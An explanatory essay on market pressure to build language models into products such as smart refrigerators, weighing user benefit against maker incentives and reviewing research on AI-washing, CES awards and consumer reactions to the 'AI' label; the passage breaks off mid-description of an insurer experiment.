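# Market pressure to add language models to products that gain nothing from them

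## What it means for a product to gain nothing from a language model

Companies now build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, into products that people buy for other reasons, such as refrigerators, toys, televisions and office software. Some buyers benefit from this. Gratuitous integration means adding a language model that works as advertised but leaves the product's buyers no better off. It differs from AI-washing, which means claiming that a product uses AI when it does not, or overstating what its AI does.

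Samsung's Family Hub refrigerator, which the company showed in January 2026 at CES, the yearly electronics fair in Las Vegas, is a useful example because only parts of it are easy to defend. Its doors open and close by voice. When the owner tells Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant, to open the door, it swings past 90 degrees, wide enough for someone whose hands are full (Farooqui, 2026). According to The Star's *'Worst in Show' CES products include AI refrigerators*, Bixby did not always pick up the command in the noise of the hall, and a panel of consumer and privacy advocates named the refrigerator the worst product at the fair. Samsung replied, reasonably, that a trade show floor is very different from a home.

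A language model probably does nothing for the refrigerator's voice-controlled door that a handle would not. The door needs only two commands, open and close, and a program can recognize those by comparing speech with a short list of stored phrases. The door also opens at a touch, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Now Manages Ingredients*, as does a Samsung refrigerator outside the Family Hub line, the *Bespoke 4-Door Flex™ Refrigerator (29 cu. ft.) with Beverage Zone™*. Even the touch sensor may be more than people need. After four months with the 2025 model, the reviewer in Engadget's *Samsung Bespoke Fridge with AI review* still preferred to grab the handles.

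The language model that Samsung was advertising in January helps a refrigerator recognise food through a camera inside, while the compressor still does the cooling. Samsung (2025) had announced two weeks earlier that this would be the first refrigerator to include Google's Gemini. The older software recognised 37 kinds of fresh food, plus up to 50 packaged items that the owner had registered. Samsung intended the version with Gemini to recognise packaged food without registration and to read the labels that people write on their own containers. The Consumer Technology Association, which organises the fair, honoured it as the "world's first refrigerator powered by an advanced large language model" (*Family Hub™ with AI Vision Inside Powered by AI Agent*).

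### How a language model gets into an appliance

A language model is a system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text or commands in response to an input. Training consists mostly of repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting the system's internal numbers after each error. Because no programmer writes a rule for each possible request, the model can handle sentences nobody planned for, but nobody can list all its possible outputs in advance. Some models, such as Gemini, also accept pictures.

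In an appliance, a language model's output has to lead to something the machine can do. Jisun Park, Samsung's head of language AI, explained in an interview published by Samsung (2026) that the old Bixby sorted each request into one of a set of preset scenarios. For the new version, Samsung's engineers turned a device's functions into units that a language model can call, and the model plans how to use them. This version reached refrigerators too after the January fair. Digital Today reported that an owner can now tell the refrigerator that beef and mackerel have gone in and ask it to change mode, and it switches to its meat and fish setting. An owner who knows which button to press could make the same change that way.

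A list of stored phrases would handle other requests badly. In an example from Samsung (2026), the owner wants the refrigerator cooler when it gets hot outside. Bixby asks at what outdoor temperature, the owner answers 90°F, and the software stores a routine that turns on extra cooling above that point. The example doesn't show how many people want to have that conversation.

A product maker, the company that sells the finished product under its own name, does not need to train a model to offer any of this. It can rent one from a model provider, a company that supplies models, usually over the internet and often to many product makers. The appliance sends a sentence or a picture to the provider's computers and receives the answer a moment later. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) explains that Google bills for Gemini by the token, a unit of about four characters or three quarters of an English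 word. Google lists Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.75 per million tokens going in and $3.75 per million coming out, and both prices double on January 1, 2027. A request with 1,000 tokens in, most of them instructions about what the appliance can do, and 100 out would cost about a ninth of a cent. Ten such requests a day would cost about $4 a year, or $8 at the 2027 prices, though large customers can get discounts. This cost is small, but it recurs for as long as the appliance is in use, while a handle has no running cost.

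The Family Hub combines these arrangements. Park's team worked on training Bixby's model, Google supplies Gemini for the food, and Perplexity supplies answers to general questions such as how to store onions.

Older "smart" functions follow fixed rules. A washing machine with a load sensor, for example, measures the weight of the clothes, or how hard the motor has to work to turn them, and uses the reading to set the amount of water and the running time. The same reading always gives the same result, and the machine needs no internet connection or conversation. Sellers now use the label "AI" for both these functions and those that rely on language models. The Family Hub's list includes an "AI inverter compressor" and "AI temperature control", which Samsung does not present as language models, and an energy-saving mode that, according to The Asia Business Daily, cuts electricity use by up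 to 25%. A buyer could reasonably want that mode and have no use for Bixby.

### The with-and-without test

User benefit is what the product with the model is worth to its user, minus what the same product without it is worth. The comparison has to count what the user gives up as well as what the user gets:

*user benefit = value of what the model adds − (extra price + delay + upkeep + loss of privacy)*

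Integration is gratuitous when the result is zero or less.

The comparison has to be with the same product without the language model, because comparing a Family Hub with a basic refrigerator credits the model for the screen, the camera and the plumbing. Reviewers' favourite features tend to be the plumbing. Engadget's reviewer thought the self-refilling water pitcher was reason enough to choose the refrigerator, and Gallagher (2026), in *This smart refrigerator has a 9-inch screen with voice control*, said much the same of the crushed ice. The four-month test comes close to a verdict on the AI, and it is mixed. Bixby kept switching on by accident, and the reviewer wished it would go away, but food recognition made shopping easier and suggested recipes for leftovers.

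That second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the refrigerator in the test did not yet have Gemini. The reviewer got those benefits from the older image recognition, which could identify 37 fresh foods. A fair test of the language model would measure whether, and by how much, Gemini improves on that older software.

How much a product gains from a language model also depends on what the buyer already owns. In *Samsung Bespoke Fridge is a Pricey Way to Use Gemini AI*, Captain (2026) used a phone to photograph a cupboard holding about 30 items, and the Gemini app returned a nearly complete list and three ideas for dinner. A phone can also photograph the freezer and the door shelves, where the refrigerator cannot identify food. I think the refrigerator is still more convenient in one way, because its camera records food without anyone remembering to take a picture, which matters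 to a person standing in a shop. But an owner with a phone gains little beyond that convenience.

The drawbacks are easier to list than to measure. Gallagher counts slow reactions from Bixby and the screen among the reasons to avoid the refrigerator, and Dorresteijn (2026) complains about the display's speed in *Samsung's new Family Hub fridge is no faster than my five-year-old one*. Neither separates the delay caused by the language model from the delay caused by other software. The owner also has to maintain a Wi-Fi connection, an account, and a food list that, as Samsung concedes in its footnotes, they may need to check and correct by hand. The camera and the account also raise a privacy concern, because together they produce a record of what a household eats.

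An example with invented figures shows how the sum works. Two refrigerators differ only in that one has a language model, which adds $300 to the price. A household keeps its refrigerator for ten years and makes four spoken requests a day. Nine in ten requests succeed, and each saves five seconds over pressing buttons, including the wait for a reply. The other one in ten fails and wastes 20 seconds. The net saving is ten seconds a day, or about ten hours over the ten years, and the household values that time at $15 an hour. Food recognition prevents $20 of waste a year, but correcting the list takes a minute a week, and the household would want $10 a year to put up with the camera.

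| Over ten years (invented figures) | Value to the household |
|---|---|
| Time saved by voice requests | +$152 |
| Food not wasted | +$200 |
| Extra price | −$300 |
| Time spent correcting the list | −$130 |
| Loss of privacy | −$100 |
| User benefit | −$178 |

The household ends up $178 worse off, even though the model works nine times in ten. This result depends almost entirely on how much food waste is prevented. The household would break even at $38 of waste prevented a year, and a large family that throws out a lot of food could save much more than that. A household that already photographs its shelves with a phone can expect to save almost nothing on food.

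### Four cases that look alike on the box

Some products advertised as using AI do not use it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged this about the shopping app Nate in a complaint filed against its former chief executive in April 2025. According to the complaint, as summarized in *AI Washing* (Fernandes, Glonina and colleagues, 2026), the company sought investment for an app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases, while contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered the orders by hand. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) classifies such conduct as "fictitious AI claims".

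Other products do use AI, but their sellers overstate what it can do. Elsayed's example is a service that is advertised as fully autonomous and 99% accurate but depends on human staff. Milder overstatements are common. The award entry for Samsung's Family Hub, for example, promises recognition of "unlimited items", but Samsung warns in its footnotes that some food may be listed as unknown.

Both of these are AI-washing. Regulators coined the term, according to Fernandes and colleagues, on the model of "greenwashing", the practice of making a company look more sustainable than it is. (People also use "AI-washing" for blaming layoffs on AI, which is a separate subject.)

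Some AI is real and does what the seller says, but is useless to the buyer. Elsayed's category of "tokenism" comes close to this. It covers superficial features added to justify AI branding "without real value-add", such as a basic model that does not change outcomes. But Elsayed treats tokenism as a form of misrepresentation, and gives no way to tell whether value is real or whose value counts. A company that promises a door that opens on command, and delivers one, misrepresents nothing, even if the feature is useless to the buyer. Tokenism also depends on the seller's motive, but a product maker may sincerely believe in a feature that does nothing for anyone. The with-and-without test gives the same result whatever the maker believes.

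Either problem can occur without the other. Nate's customers, for example, may have been happy with purchases that a person typed in.

Some AI features are useful only to some buyers. Samsung (2026) has updated certain washing machines so that owners can ask when the laundry will finish and hear the answer. Washing machines commonly show the remaining time on the front, so the spoken answer adds nothing for someone looking at the display, though it may help a blind person a good deal.

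### Whose benefit, and when

Disability is the best reason to be careful about calling a feature useless. TechStory points out that voice commands would help someone with arthritis or limited mobility who struggles to grip and pull a heavy refrigerator door, even if an able-bodied reviewer prefers the handle. Under the with-and-without test, however, most of this benefit would remain without the language model, because it comes from the motor and plain voice control. The model adds tolerance for free phrasing, which could matter a lot to someone who has trouble remembering or pronouncing a set command, provided that Bixby recognises their speech at all. Samsung limits Bixby to certain accents and dialects of a short list of languages.

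Adding a language model to a product can benefit some users and not others. Saying that the product gains nothing from it is therefore a generalization about its buyers, which can be true of nearly all of them and badly wrong about a few.

A product that gains nothing from a language model when it is sold may gain something later. The update that Samsung announced in September 2026 brings Gemini's food recognition to camera-equipped refrigerators that went on sale as early as 2021. Someone who bought one and found the camera pointless may now find it useful, without buying new hardware. Defenders of early integration can fairly cite this, but the buyer pays on the day of purchase, and the improvement may or may not come. Samsung reserves the right to change features without notice, and it promises software updates for up to seven years after launch on its Wi-Fi appliances, starting with 2024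 models. Many refrigerators last longer than that, so a buyer who takes future improvements into account should also consider the years after the updates end.

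## Why companies add models that their users do not need

In the refrigerator example, the language model left the household $178 worse off. The product maker's calculation is different and may barely include that loss.

### The maker's side of the sum

A maker interested only in money will add a language model when:

*extra sales revenue + gain in company valuation + later income from data and subscriptions > cost of adding the model*

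Extra sales revenue comes from selling more units or charging more for each. The gain in company valuation is the extra amount investors will pay for a company with AI in its products. Share prices are supposed to reflect future income already, so to avoid double counting, this term should include only enthusiasm beyond what extra sales revenue and later income justify. Later income is what the maker earns after the sale by using or selling data, charging a monthly fee, or accepting payment from another company that wants its software on the device. The cost includes engineering, support and the model provider's bills.

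User benefit affects this condition only through the first term. Buyers who expect a feature to be useful may pay extra for it or switch brands to get it, while most investors will never use the refrigerator. Subscriptions that owners take out because they like the feature also count as sales in the first term. Even this term depends on the benefit buyers expect in the shop, which may be more than they get at home.

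Suppose a company worth $10 billion puts a language model into the 100,000 refrigerators it sells in a year, and buyers neither pay extra for it nor avoid it. Engineering costs $4 million. At the earlier estimate of $8 per refrigerator a year, the provider's bills come to $8 million over ten years. Data and subscriptions bring in $3 per refrigerator a year, or $3 million over the same period, so the company loses $9 million. But if the announcement raises its share price by 0.1%, shareholders gain $10 million, and the condition holds even though users gain nothing.

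The shareholders who profit may not be the ones who bear the cost, because the share price rises at once while the company pays the provider over ten years. If the price later falls back, anyone who sold in between keeps the profit, and these sellers can include the executives who approved the feature.

### A game that both firms lose

Competition can also push a company to add a model, even without pressure from investors. Suppose two firms sell similar refrigerators, and each decides whether to add a language model that does nothing for users. The profits below are invented.

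| Profits | Firm B leaves it out | Firm B adds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A leaves it out** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 13 |
| **Firm A adds it** | A 13, B 6 | A 9, B 9 |

If company B leaves the language model out, company A earns 13 by adding one and 10 by leaving it out. If B adds one, A earns 9 by adding one and 6 by leaving it out. A therefore earns 3 more by adding a model whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies add a model and earn 9 each, although they would earn 10 each if both left it out.

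The numbers are calculated from the cost of adding the model and the profit it takes from a rival. Adding the model costs 1, and a firm that adds it alone takes 4 in profit from its rival because some buyers choose the product whose box mentions AI. If both firms add it, no buyers switch, and each firm still bears the cost. Adding the model is therefore worthwhile for a firm whenever the profit taken from the rival exceeds the cost, even though the two firms together lose money whenever the cost is above zero.

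The result would change under several other assumptions. If the label attracted so few buyers that it took only half a unit from the rival, a firm adding the model alone would earn 9.5, and both firms would leave it out. If enough people went looking for a plain refrigerator, a firm without the model might keep 9.5 when its rival adds one. That is more than the 9 it would earn by adding one too, so one firm would add the model and the other would not. If the feature were useful enough to bring each firm 2 in new business, both would earn 11 and be better off for adding it.

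Firms that compete year after year can also hold back, as long as each expects the other to retaliate. A firm that adds the model first gains 3 this year, then loses 1 in every later year once its rival has followed. Holding back is worthwhile if the firm values next year's profit at three quarters or more of this year's. Two patient companies can meet that condition without much difficulty, but it is much harder to meet in a market with ten makers and new ones arriving, or for an executive who expects to leave within two years.

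### Why a cheap claim tells investors so little

The game is based on the assumption that people respond to a feature that is worth nothing. One possible reason is that they cannot see which companies are good at AI, so they have to judge by outward signs.

The economist Michael Spence analysed this problem in 1973, using job applicants who know their own ability better than employers do. He concluded that a signal separates the strong from the weak only if it is harder or more expensive for the weak to produce. Suppose investors will pay $50 million extra for a company they believe is strong in AI. Building a research team that produces real inventions costs a strong company $30 million and a weak one, which has to start from nothing, $70 million. Only the strong company gains by building the team, so investors can treat it as evidence of strength. A press release costs either company perhaps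 $100,000, so both will issue one and investors cannot use it to tell them apart.

Once every company issues the press release, investors learn nothing from it. If one company in five is strong, a claim is worth the average across all companies, $10 million. Companies still make the claim because investors would now see silence as an admission of weakness, and avoiding that costs only $100,000.

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, argue that generative AI lets companies produce impressive technical prose about AI with little effort, whether or not they can do what it describes. They report that the number of firms on China's domestic stock exchanges mentioning AI in quarterly communications grew by more than 380% between late 2022 and mid-2025. They think real use can't plausibly have grown that fast, but they don't measure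 it, and companies did start using a lot of AI in those years.

Changing a label costs even less. In October 2026, Microsoft, Meta and IBM all replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, in their earnings releases in the same week, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026). Occasionally a new label also raises a company's share price sharply. Dhanorkar, a scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, recounted in The Conversation that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced in April 2026, in vague terms, that it would turn to AI. One case doesn't establish a rule, but other executives will have noticed the rise.

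A signal can stay informative even when it becomes easy to imitate. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) presents a theoretical model of people who use AI to look more able, for example in a cover letter. When weaker applicants can imitate a good letter, stronger ones may respond with a much better letter, or with evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. Employers may then still learn who is able, but applicants work harder to prove it, and the extra effort can outweigh what the AI saved. The model is about people, not products, but it suggests that good companies will have to show investors something harder to produce than a slogan.

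Adding a language model to a refrigerator costs more than a slogan, but by Spence's test it is a weak sign of ability, because the maker can rent the model. A company with no AI researchers can run a Gemini voice assistant for about the same cost as a company with hundreds. Either company can then truthfully say its product contains AI, so honest companies may sometimes add a model their users don't need instead of AI-washing.

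### What investors reward

Executives believe that investors want to hear about AI. John Butters, an analyst at the financial data company FactSet, searched transcripts of the calls on which large US companies discuss their quarterly results. *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"* (Butters, 2026) reports that the term "AI" appeared in 337 of 498 calls held between mid-March and June 11, or 68%. The five-year average was 164. Technology companies accounted for only 71 of the 337, and financial companies for 69. The count includes warnings and passing remarks about AI, so it measures attention more than boasting.

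Boasting is harder to measure, because someone has to compare what a company says with what it does. *AI Washing* (Boyuan Li, 2025) makes this comparison for US companies, and *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) makes it for Chinese ones. Li's finance paper is unrelated to the work of the same title by Fernandes and colleagues. The share-price figures in the table are for one standard deviation more talk, roughly the gap between an average company and one that talks more than five companies in six. Li's figures come from a later conference poster on the same research.

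| | Li | Wen and Guo |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 721 US listed firms outside the technology sector | About 2,300 Chinese listed firms outside finance and information technology |
| Period | 2016 to mid-2024 | 2018 to mid-2025 |
| Talk | AI terms in managers' prepared remarks on earnings calls | AI terms in reports and presentations, with extra weight where the pictures don't support the text |
| Action | Share of jobs involving AI, from employees' résumés | Quality of patents, spending on software and data, and pay of research staff |
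| Share price at first | +0.2% over three days | +1.3% over seven days |
| Share price later | −1.9% within a year | About −7% over 180 days, at firms with much talk and little action |

In both countries, companies that talk more about AI also do more with it, mostly because large, rich companies do both. But when Li compared each company with its own past, companies that began talking more about AI did not go on to hire more people to work on it over the next two years. Before 2019, more talk did predict more hiring. Wen and Guo also found no link in China, except among companies short of money, where more talk was weakly associated with less investment a few quarters later.

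In the Chinese data, Wen and Guo label 12.4% of observations as AI-washing, meaning that the company was in the top 30% of its industry for talk and in the bottom half for action over the following year. If talk and action were unrelated, 15% of observations would meet both cut-offs by chance, so the 12.4% is very weak evidence of how common AI-washing is. Their measure of action also isn't specific to AI, so a company that patents better pumps scores well on it.

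The later fall in share prices is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Wen and Guo identify the companies with little action over the same year in which they measure the fall. A company that runs into unrelated trouble that year may both cut its research and lose value, and it would appear in the data as an AI-washer that investors had punished. The short-run rise does not have this problem. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper that ranks companies' talk against their AI effort in a similar way, also reports an early overreaction, with companies whose talk exceeded their effort overvalued for about three quarters.

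To make talk comparable with staffing, Li counted only statements about AI that companies said they were developing themselves, and dropped those about buying it or working with a partner. This matters a great deal for refrigerators, because a maker that rents Gemini and says so is counted under neither talk nor staffing. Li's results are about AI-washing, so they are only indirect evidence of what a company gains by putting a rented model into a product. The most likely link is that investors who reward statements about AI will also reward a product launch that gives managers something to make statements about.

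Li's most persuasive evidence concerns motive. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, companies whose chief executives had much of their personal wealth tied to the share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations relative to companies whose chief executives had little at stake. Their AI hiring did not rise to match. Companies also talked much more about AI on calls held within a week of selling new shares, again with no extra hiring, and investors rewarded the talk on those calls about seven times as strongly as usual.

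The same incentive could work further down a company. A manager whose bonus depends on launching a certain number of AI features has a reason to launch them that is unrelated to the buyer or the company's valuation. In the maker's condition, that bonus is a private reward for the person deciding. Li's results on chief executives' pay make this plausible, but they do not measure the effect for product managers.

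If Li's figures applied to a product announcement, the refrigerator company, worth $10 billion, would first gain 0.2%, or $20 million, which is more than twice the $9 million shortfall. It would later lose 1.9%, or $190 million. Adding the model would therefore be profitable for anyone who planned to sell soon and a bad decision for everyone else. Professional investors seem to know this. Li found that funds specialising in AI held less of the companies that talked about AI without hiring for it. In China, Wen and Guo found that short-term funds bought shares after such talk, while long-term funds sold them.

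### Rivals and suppliers

Michael Ni, an analyst at Constellation Research, told The Daily Upside that competition puts pressure on CEOs, who "have to message to investors that they are not falling behind." Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, tested a similar idea. Ju sorted each company and its peers into ten groups twice, once by how much they said about AI investments already made and once by the share of their staff with AI skills. A company's score is its group number for talk minus its group number for staff, so a company in the eighth group for talk and the third for staff scores +5. Ju then compared the scores with how much the company's closest competitors had spent on research over five years, relative to its own spending.

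Companies under more pressure overstated more. An increase in pressure of one standard deviation raised the score by 0.78 of a group, about 15% of the score's usual spread, which is a real but not large effect. Pressure increased both talk and investment, but talk more. To test whether companies that exaggerate just happen to work in research-heavy industries, Ju also looked at tax credits that encouraged research by competitors based in other US states. The result held with these credits, which raise the pressure on a company without directly changing its own research budget.

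This fits the two-firm game, in which each firm's best reply to a rival's AI is more AI of its own. According to a later abstract of *Caught up in the AI rat race*, however, the effect disappears where talking about AI would reveal valuable secrets. Companies that overstated under pressure later raised more capital than those that reported accurately, so the gain of 3 in the game may be real, if temporary. They also ran less efficiently.

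It is less certain whether the pressure spreads and does damage across a whole industry. *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese listed companies had fewer green technology patents between 2006 and 2024 when their peers made more vague statements about AI. The correlation is weak, at −0.18, and many other things changed in Chinese industry over those years. The study also included a simulation of firms that react to one another, and concluded that a mix of policies would improve the market. Because the simulated firms follow rules set by its designers, the simulation can show that a spiral of empty claims is possible, but not whether one is happening in real markets.

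Suppliers also pay companies directly to include their models. Google began paying Samsung in January 2025 to preinstall its Gemini app on phones and other devices. Nylen's *Google paid Samsung 'enormous sums' for Gemini AI app installs* cites a Google executive's testimony in a US antitrust case that Google pays a fixed monthly sum for each device, plus a share of what it earns from subscriptions and advertising in the app. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had also made Samsung offers, according to ChannelNews' *Google Forks Out 'Enormous' Sums to Samsung to Preload Gemini AI App*.

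Payments like these can be almost enough on their own to meet the maker's condition. A maker that rents a model has to earn back what the provider charges, but one that accepts a payment for every device has income from the model before any owner uses it. The provider pays because it wants people to get used to its assistant before they get used to a competitor's. The testimony was about an app, mainly on phones, and it doesn't show that Google pays for Gemini's place in the Family Hub refrigerator.

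In September 2025 the court barred Google from making exclusive deals and from tying its apps together, but let it keep paying device makers to install Gemini. According to Android Authority, the court reasoned that ending such payments could do "crippling" harm to hardware makers, which suggests that some of them rely heavily on the money. *Google Hit With Major Blow As Judge Forces Annual Renegotiation* (Ashraf, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the judge limited the contracts to one year. Yearly contracts give competing providers a chance to outbid Google, but they give device makers no new reason to ship a phone without an assistant.

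Chip makers and cloud companies also gain, less visibly, when language models are added to products. A refrigerator that sends pictures to a language model uses computing power that an ordinary one does not, and these companies sell that computing power. This gives them a reason to offer product makers discounts and engineering help, though an incentive is weaker evidence of pressure than a contract presented in court.

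### Whether the fall in AI shares has changed the sum

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite closed on November 5 about 12% below its October record. If investors have lost enthusiasm for AI, adding a model to a product should do less to raise a company's valuation.

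The benefit of mentioning AI has probably shrunk, at least for vague promises, but the fall in share prices doesn't prove it. Li and Wen and Guo both measured share prices against the wider market. A refrigerator maker benefits from mentioning AI if its shares do better than those of a competitor that doesn't, and that could still happen while both fall. Their data end in 2024 and 2025, too early to settle the question.

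Share prices did not consistently favor companies that mentioned AI in the first half of 2026. *More Than 65% of S&P 500 Earnings Calls for Q4 Cited "AI"* (Butters, 2026) reports that from the end of 2025 to March 10, 2026, shares in large US companies that had mentioned AI on their latest earnings calls rose 1.5% on average, against 5.6% for the rest. By June, companies that mentioned AI were ahead, with an average gain for the year of 13.1%, against 7.7% for the rest. A few very large gains produced that lead, since the median gain was 5.5% for companies that mentioned AI and 6.2% for those that did not. These comparisons do not adjust for industry or company size.

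Companies kept talking about AI. The number of calls mentioning it rose again in the spring, right after the quarter in which the companies that mentioned it had lagged. In August, Daily Chartbook (2026) reported that large US companies outside the technology sector were mentioning AI about 2.7 times as often as the year before. In early November, EconoTimes' *Companies Report AI Gains, but Most Do Not Quantify the Payoff* (2026) described companies still crediting AI for revenue and savings, mostly without giving a number. Banco Santander was an exception, reporting €194 million of business value for the first nine months of the year. If investors start insisting on figures like that, makers will have more reason to add features that earn subscriptions and less reason to add features that only sound modern.

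If investors rewarded companies less for adding language models, the other pressures would remain. The two-firm game works without a stock market as long as buyers respond to the label, and Google's payments to Samsung do not depend on Samsung's share price. Makers also plan appliances well ahead, so some refrigerators that reach shops in 2027 will reflect what investors wanted when they were planned.

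### Failed experiments

Some useless features are surely just experiments that didn't work, rather than the product of bad incentives. When ChatGPT appeared, nobody knew which products a language model would improve, and the only reliable way to find out was to build some and see what people did with them.

A company can profit from adding new features even if most of them fail. Suppose each feature costs $1 million to try, and one in ten turns out to be worth $15 million. Ten attempts cost $10 million and bring in $15 million, so the company is right to make them, even though an observer who picks one of the features at random will usually find a failure. Samsung's older refrigerator cameras, which the Gemini update may yet make useful, might be an example. In Li's figures, companies that hired one standard deviation more people to work on AI saw their shares do 9.3% better over the following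 year. Serious attempts therefore seem to pay off on average, though successful companies also find it easier to hire.

Some of the evidence against companies that talk up AI fits this explanation just as well. Wen and Guo found that the companies they labelled as AI-washers had also been unusually keen on blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, with no sign that related business followed. They interpret this as a habit of telling investors about whatever is in fashion. But a company that tries every new technology and usually fails would have much the same record.

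The timing of executives' talk about AI counts against experimentation as an explanation for what they say, because experimenting gives a company no reason to discuss AI more in the week it sells shares. The timing is weaker evidence about what engineers build.

For features, a company's behavior after the launch is the better clue. A company that wants to learn whether a language model is useful can give it to some customers and not others, record how many still use it after three months, and remove it if they have stopped. If the company switches the feature on for everyone, it has no customers without the feature to compare with those who have it. Buyers also pay for the failures: in the arithmetic above, they have paid for nine features that failed and may not own the product with the one that worked.

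## How common the practice is, and whether buyers want it

Companies have plenty of reasons to add language models that their users don't need, but nobody knows how often they do it. The nearest thing to a count is seven years old and covers start-ups, not products.

### The 40% figure

*The State of AI 2019*, a report by the British venture capital firm MMC Ventures, individually reviewed 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European countries. It found evidence of AI "material to a company's value proposition" at 1,580 of them, or 56%, which MMC rounded to "approximately 60%". The popular claim that 40% of AI start-ups don't use AI seems to come from subtracting the rounded figure from 100. Without rounding, the remainder is 1,250 companies, or 44%.

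Some of those 1,250 companies may have used AI. A start-up that used it only to sort customers' emails would have failed MMC's test. The headline of Legal IT Insider's *It's official* (2019) states that 40% of AI start-ups do not use AI at all, but the article makes the weaker claim that there was "little evidence" of AI in their products. It adds that MMC relied on public information and interviews with executives, so a company that kept its methods private could have appeared to have no AI. According to the business school HEC Paris, many of the companies did not advertise themselves as AI companies, in which case someone else had misclassified them.

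The 44% is therefore a poor estimate of AI-washing, and it doesn't measure gratuitous integration, because a company could pass MMC's test with a product that nobody needed. Repeating the review now would reveal less than it did in 2019, because far more companies would pass now that any start-up can rent a language model and build its sales pitch around it.

### What an audit would have to do

No representative audit of consumer goods for false AI claims, or for AI that is real but useless, appears to exist as of December 2026. One obstacle is that researchers have not agreed on what to look for. Elsayed found no consistent criteria for deciding whether, or how badly, a company is AI-washing. Researchers have also concentrated on documents. None of the methods Wen and Guo review, for example, requires opening a product.

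An audit of false AI claims would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could draw a random sample of products that advertise AI, take them apart, and monitor what they send over the internet. With 400 products, the estimated share making false claims would usually be within five percentage points of the true share.

Gratuitous integration is harder to audit because the auditor has to compare the product with and without the model, and the maker may not sell a version without it. The result also depends on who is using the product. Even a simple product can be hard to classify. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) describes computer mice sold as AI-assisted whose only AI is a button that opens a chatbot. The button does open a real chatbot, but the mouse points and clicks as it did before, so an auditor could call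 the AI useless or credit it with a tiny benefit for saving a click.

### The worst products at CES

Without an audit, the most visible evidence is the opinion of people who see many products. Repair.org, a trade association for the repair industry, runs the "Worst in Show" awards at CES. In 2025 the judges looked for the "least repairable, least private, and least sustainable" products, according to *Not all tech at CES is good* (Parvini, 2025). The 2026 announcement from iFixit (2026), a company that campaigns for the right to repair, describes much the same aims. Judges came from groups including iFixit, Consumer Reports, the digital rights group EFF and the consumer group PIRG.

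Unlike most of these criteria, the category "Who asked for this?" concerns whether AI is useful. In 2025 it went to Samsung's Bespoke AI Washing Machine, which can make phone calls. Nathan Proctor of PIRG said the machine was full of "features no one needs" that make it more expensive, more fragile and harder to repair. In 2026 it went to a Bosch coffee maker with a voice assistant. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports doubted that many people want to talk to a coffee maker, and warned that buyers who pay extra for the feature could lose it if Bosch ends its link with the assistant.

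Refrigerators won the overall award in both years. LG's "AI Home Inside 2.0" model won in 2025. Gay Gordon-Byrne, head of Repair.org, objected to its screen and internet connection, and predicted shorter software support, higher energy use and expensive repairs. LG's spokesman, Christopher De Maria, replied that the company had not yet released information about energy consumption, so the criticism had no factual basis. That is a good answer on energy, but it doesn't address software support or repairs. De Maria also expected buyers who want to "elevate their kitchen experience" to appreciate the refrigerator's convenience and performance.

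Samsung's Family Hub won in 2026, both overall and for being hard to repair. The judges cited its voice control, fragile door mechanism, dependence on an internet connection, and advertising. Most of these complaints would have applied to a refrigerator with the same motor, screen and advertisements but without the language model, Gemini.

The voice-controlled door's trouble in demonstrations is closer to a test of the product. Samsung responded that a trade show is not a home, but Min (2026), in *AI-everything?*, points out that a busy kitchen is often noisy too. A few weeks of use in ordinary kitchens would show who is right. Samsung's broader case is about the home as a whole. At the 2025 fair, its vice chairman, Jong-Hee Han, talked about connecting devices and making them more personal. A washing machine that takes calls makes more sense as part of such a home than alone, though most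 people already have a phone for calls.

Five of the seven products that won awards in 2026 had AI features, but we can't estimate from this how many AI products are bad, because the judges were looking for the worst products at a fair where AI was everywhere. The judges also have interests of their own, since repair businesses gain when products are easy to repair, and Back Market, which supports the awards, sells refurbished electronics. The Consumer Technology Association, which runs CES and has no connection with the judges, has an interest in promoting its exhibitors, and it gave the same Samsung refrigerator an honor. Its panel was looking for innovation while the other judges were looking for faults, so the two verdicts are best read as informed opinions about different things.

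### What the word "AI" does to buyers

Experiments can at least separate the effect of the label from that of the product. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* describes the best-known set, published in 2024 by Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu, with more than 1,000 American adults as participants. In one experiment, two groups read the same description of a smart television, except that one group's version included the term "artificial intelligence". That group was less likely to want the television. The researchers found an effect in the same direction in all eight categories of products and services they tested. They attribute it to lower "emotional trust", roughly how comfortable people feel relying on the product.

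The effect was stronger for purchases that make people anxious, such as medical devices, financial services and expensive electronics. If that pattern holds in shops, the label would hurt sales of large refrigerators more than sales of toothbrushes.

The university's account gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much worse the versions with the term did. Accounts of the comparison also differ. The university describes a version with the term and a version without it, whereas Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that the comparison was between "AI" and "high tech", and that intention to buy fell "in every single case". If "high tech" makes a television more attractive, one labelled "AI" could do worse than one labelled "high tech" and still do better than one with no label. Electronic Specifier's *Why does AI in product descriptions reduce purchase intentions?* reports six experiments, so both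 accounts may be accurate but describe different experiments.

A company can also lie about its AI, and buyers may find out. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) tested how 401 American adults react to this, using an invented health insurer. Participants read that the insurer claimed either to use AI or not to use it. They then imagined falling ill and receiving less coverage than expected, and learned whether the insurer had used AI to calculate it. In two of the four combinations, the insurer had lied, either by claiming to use AI when it didn't or by denying that it used AI when it did.

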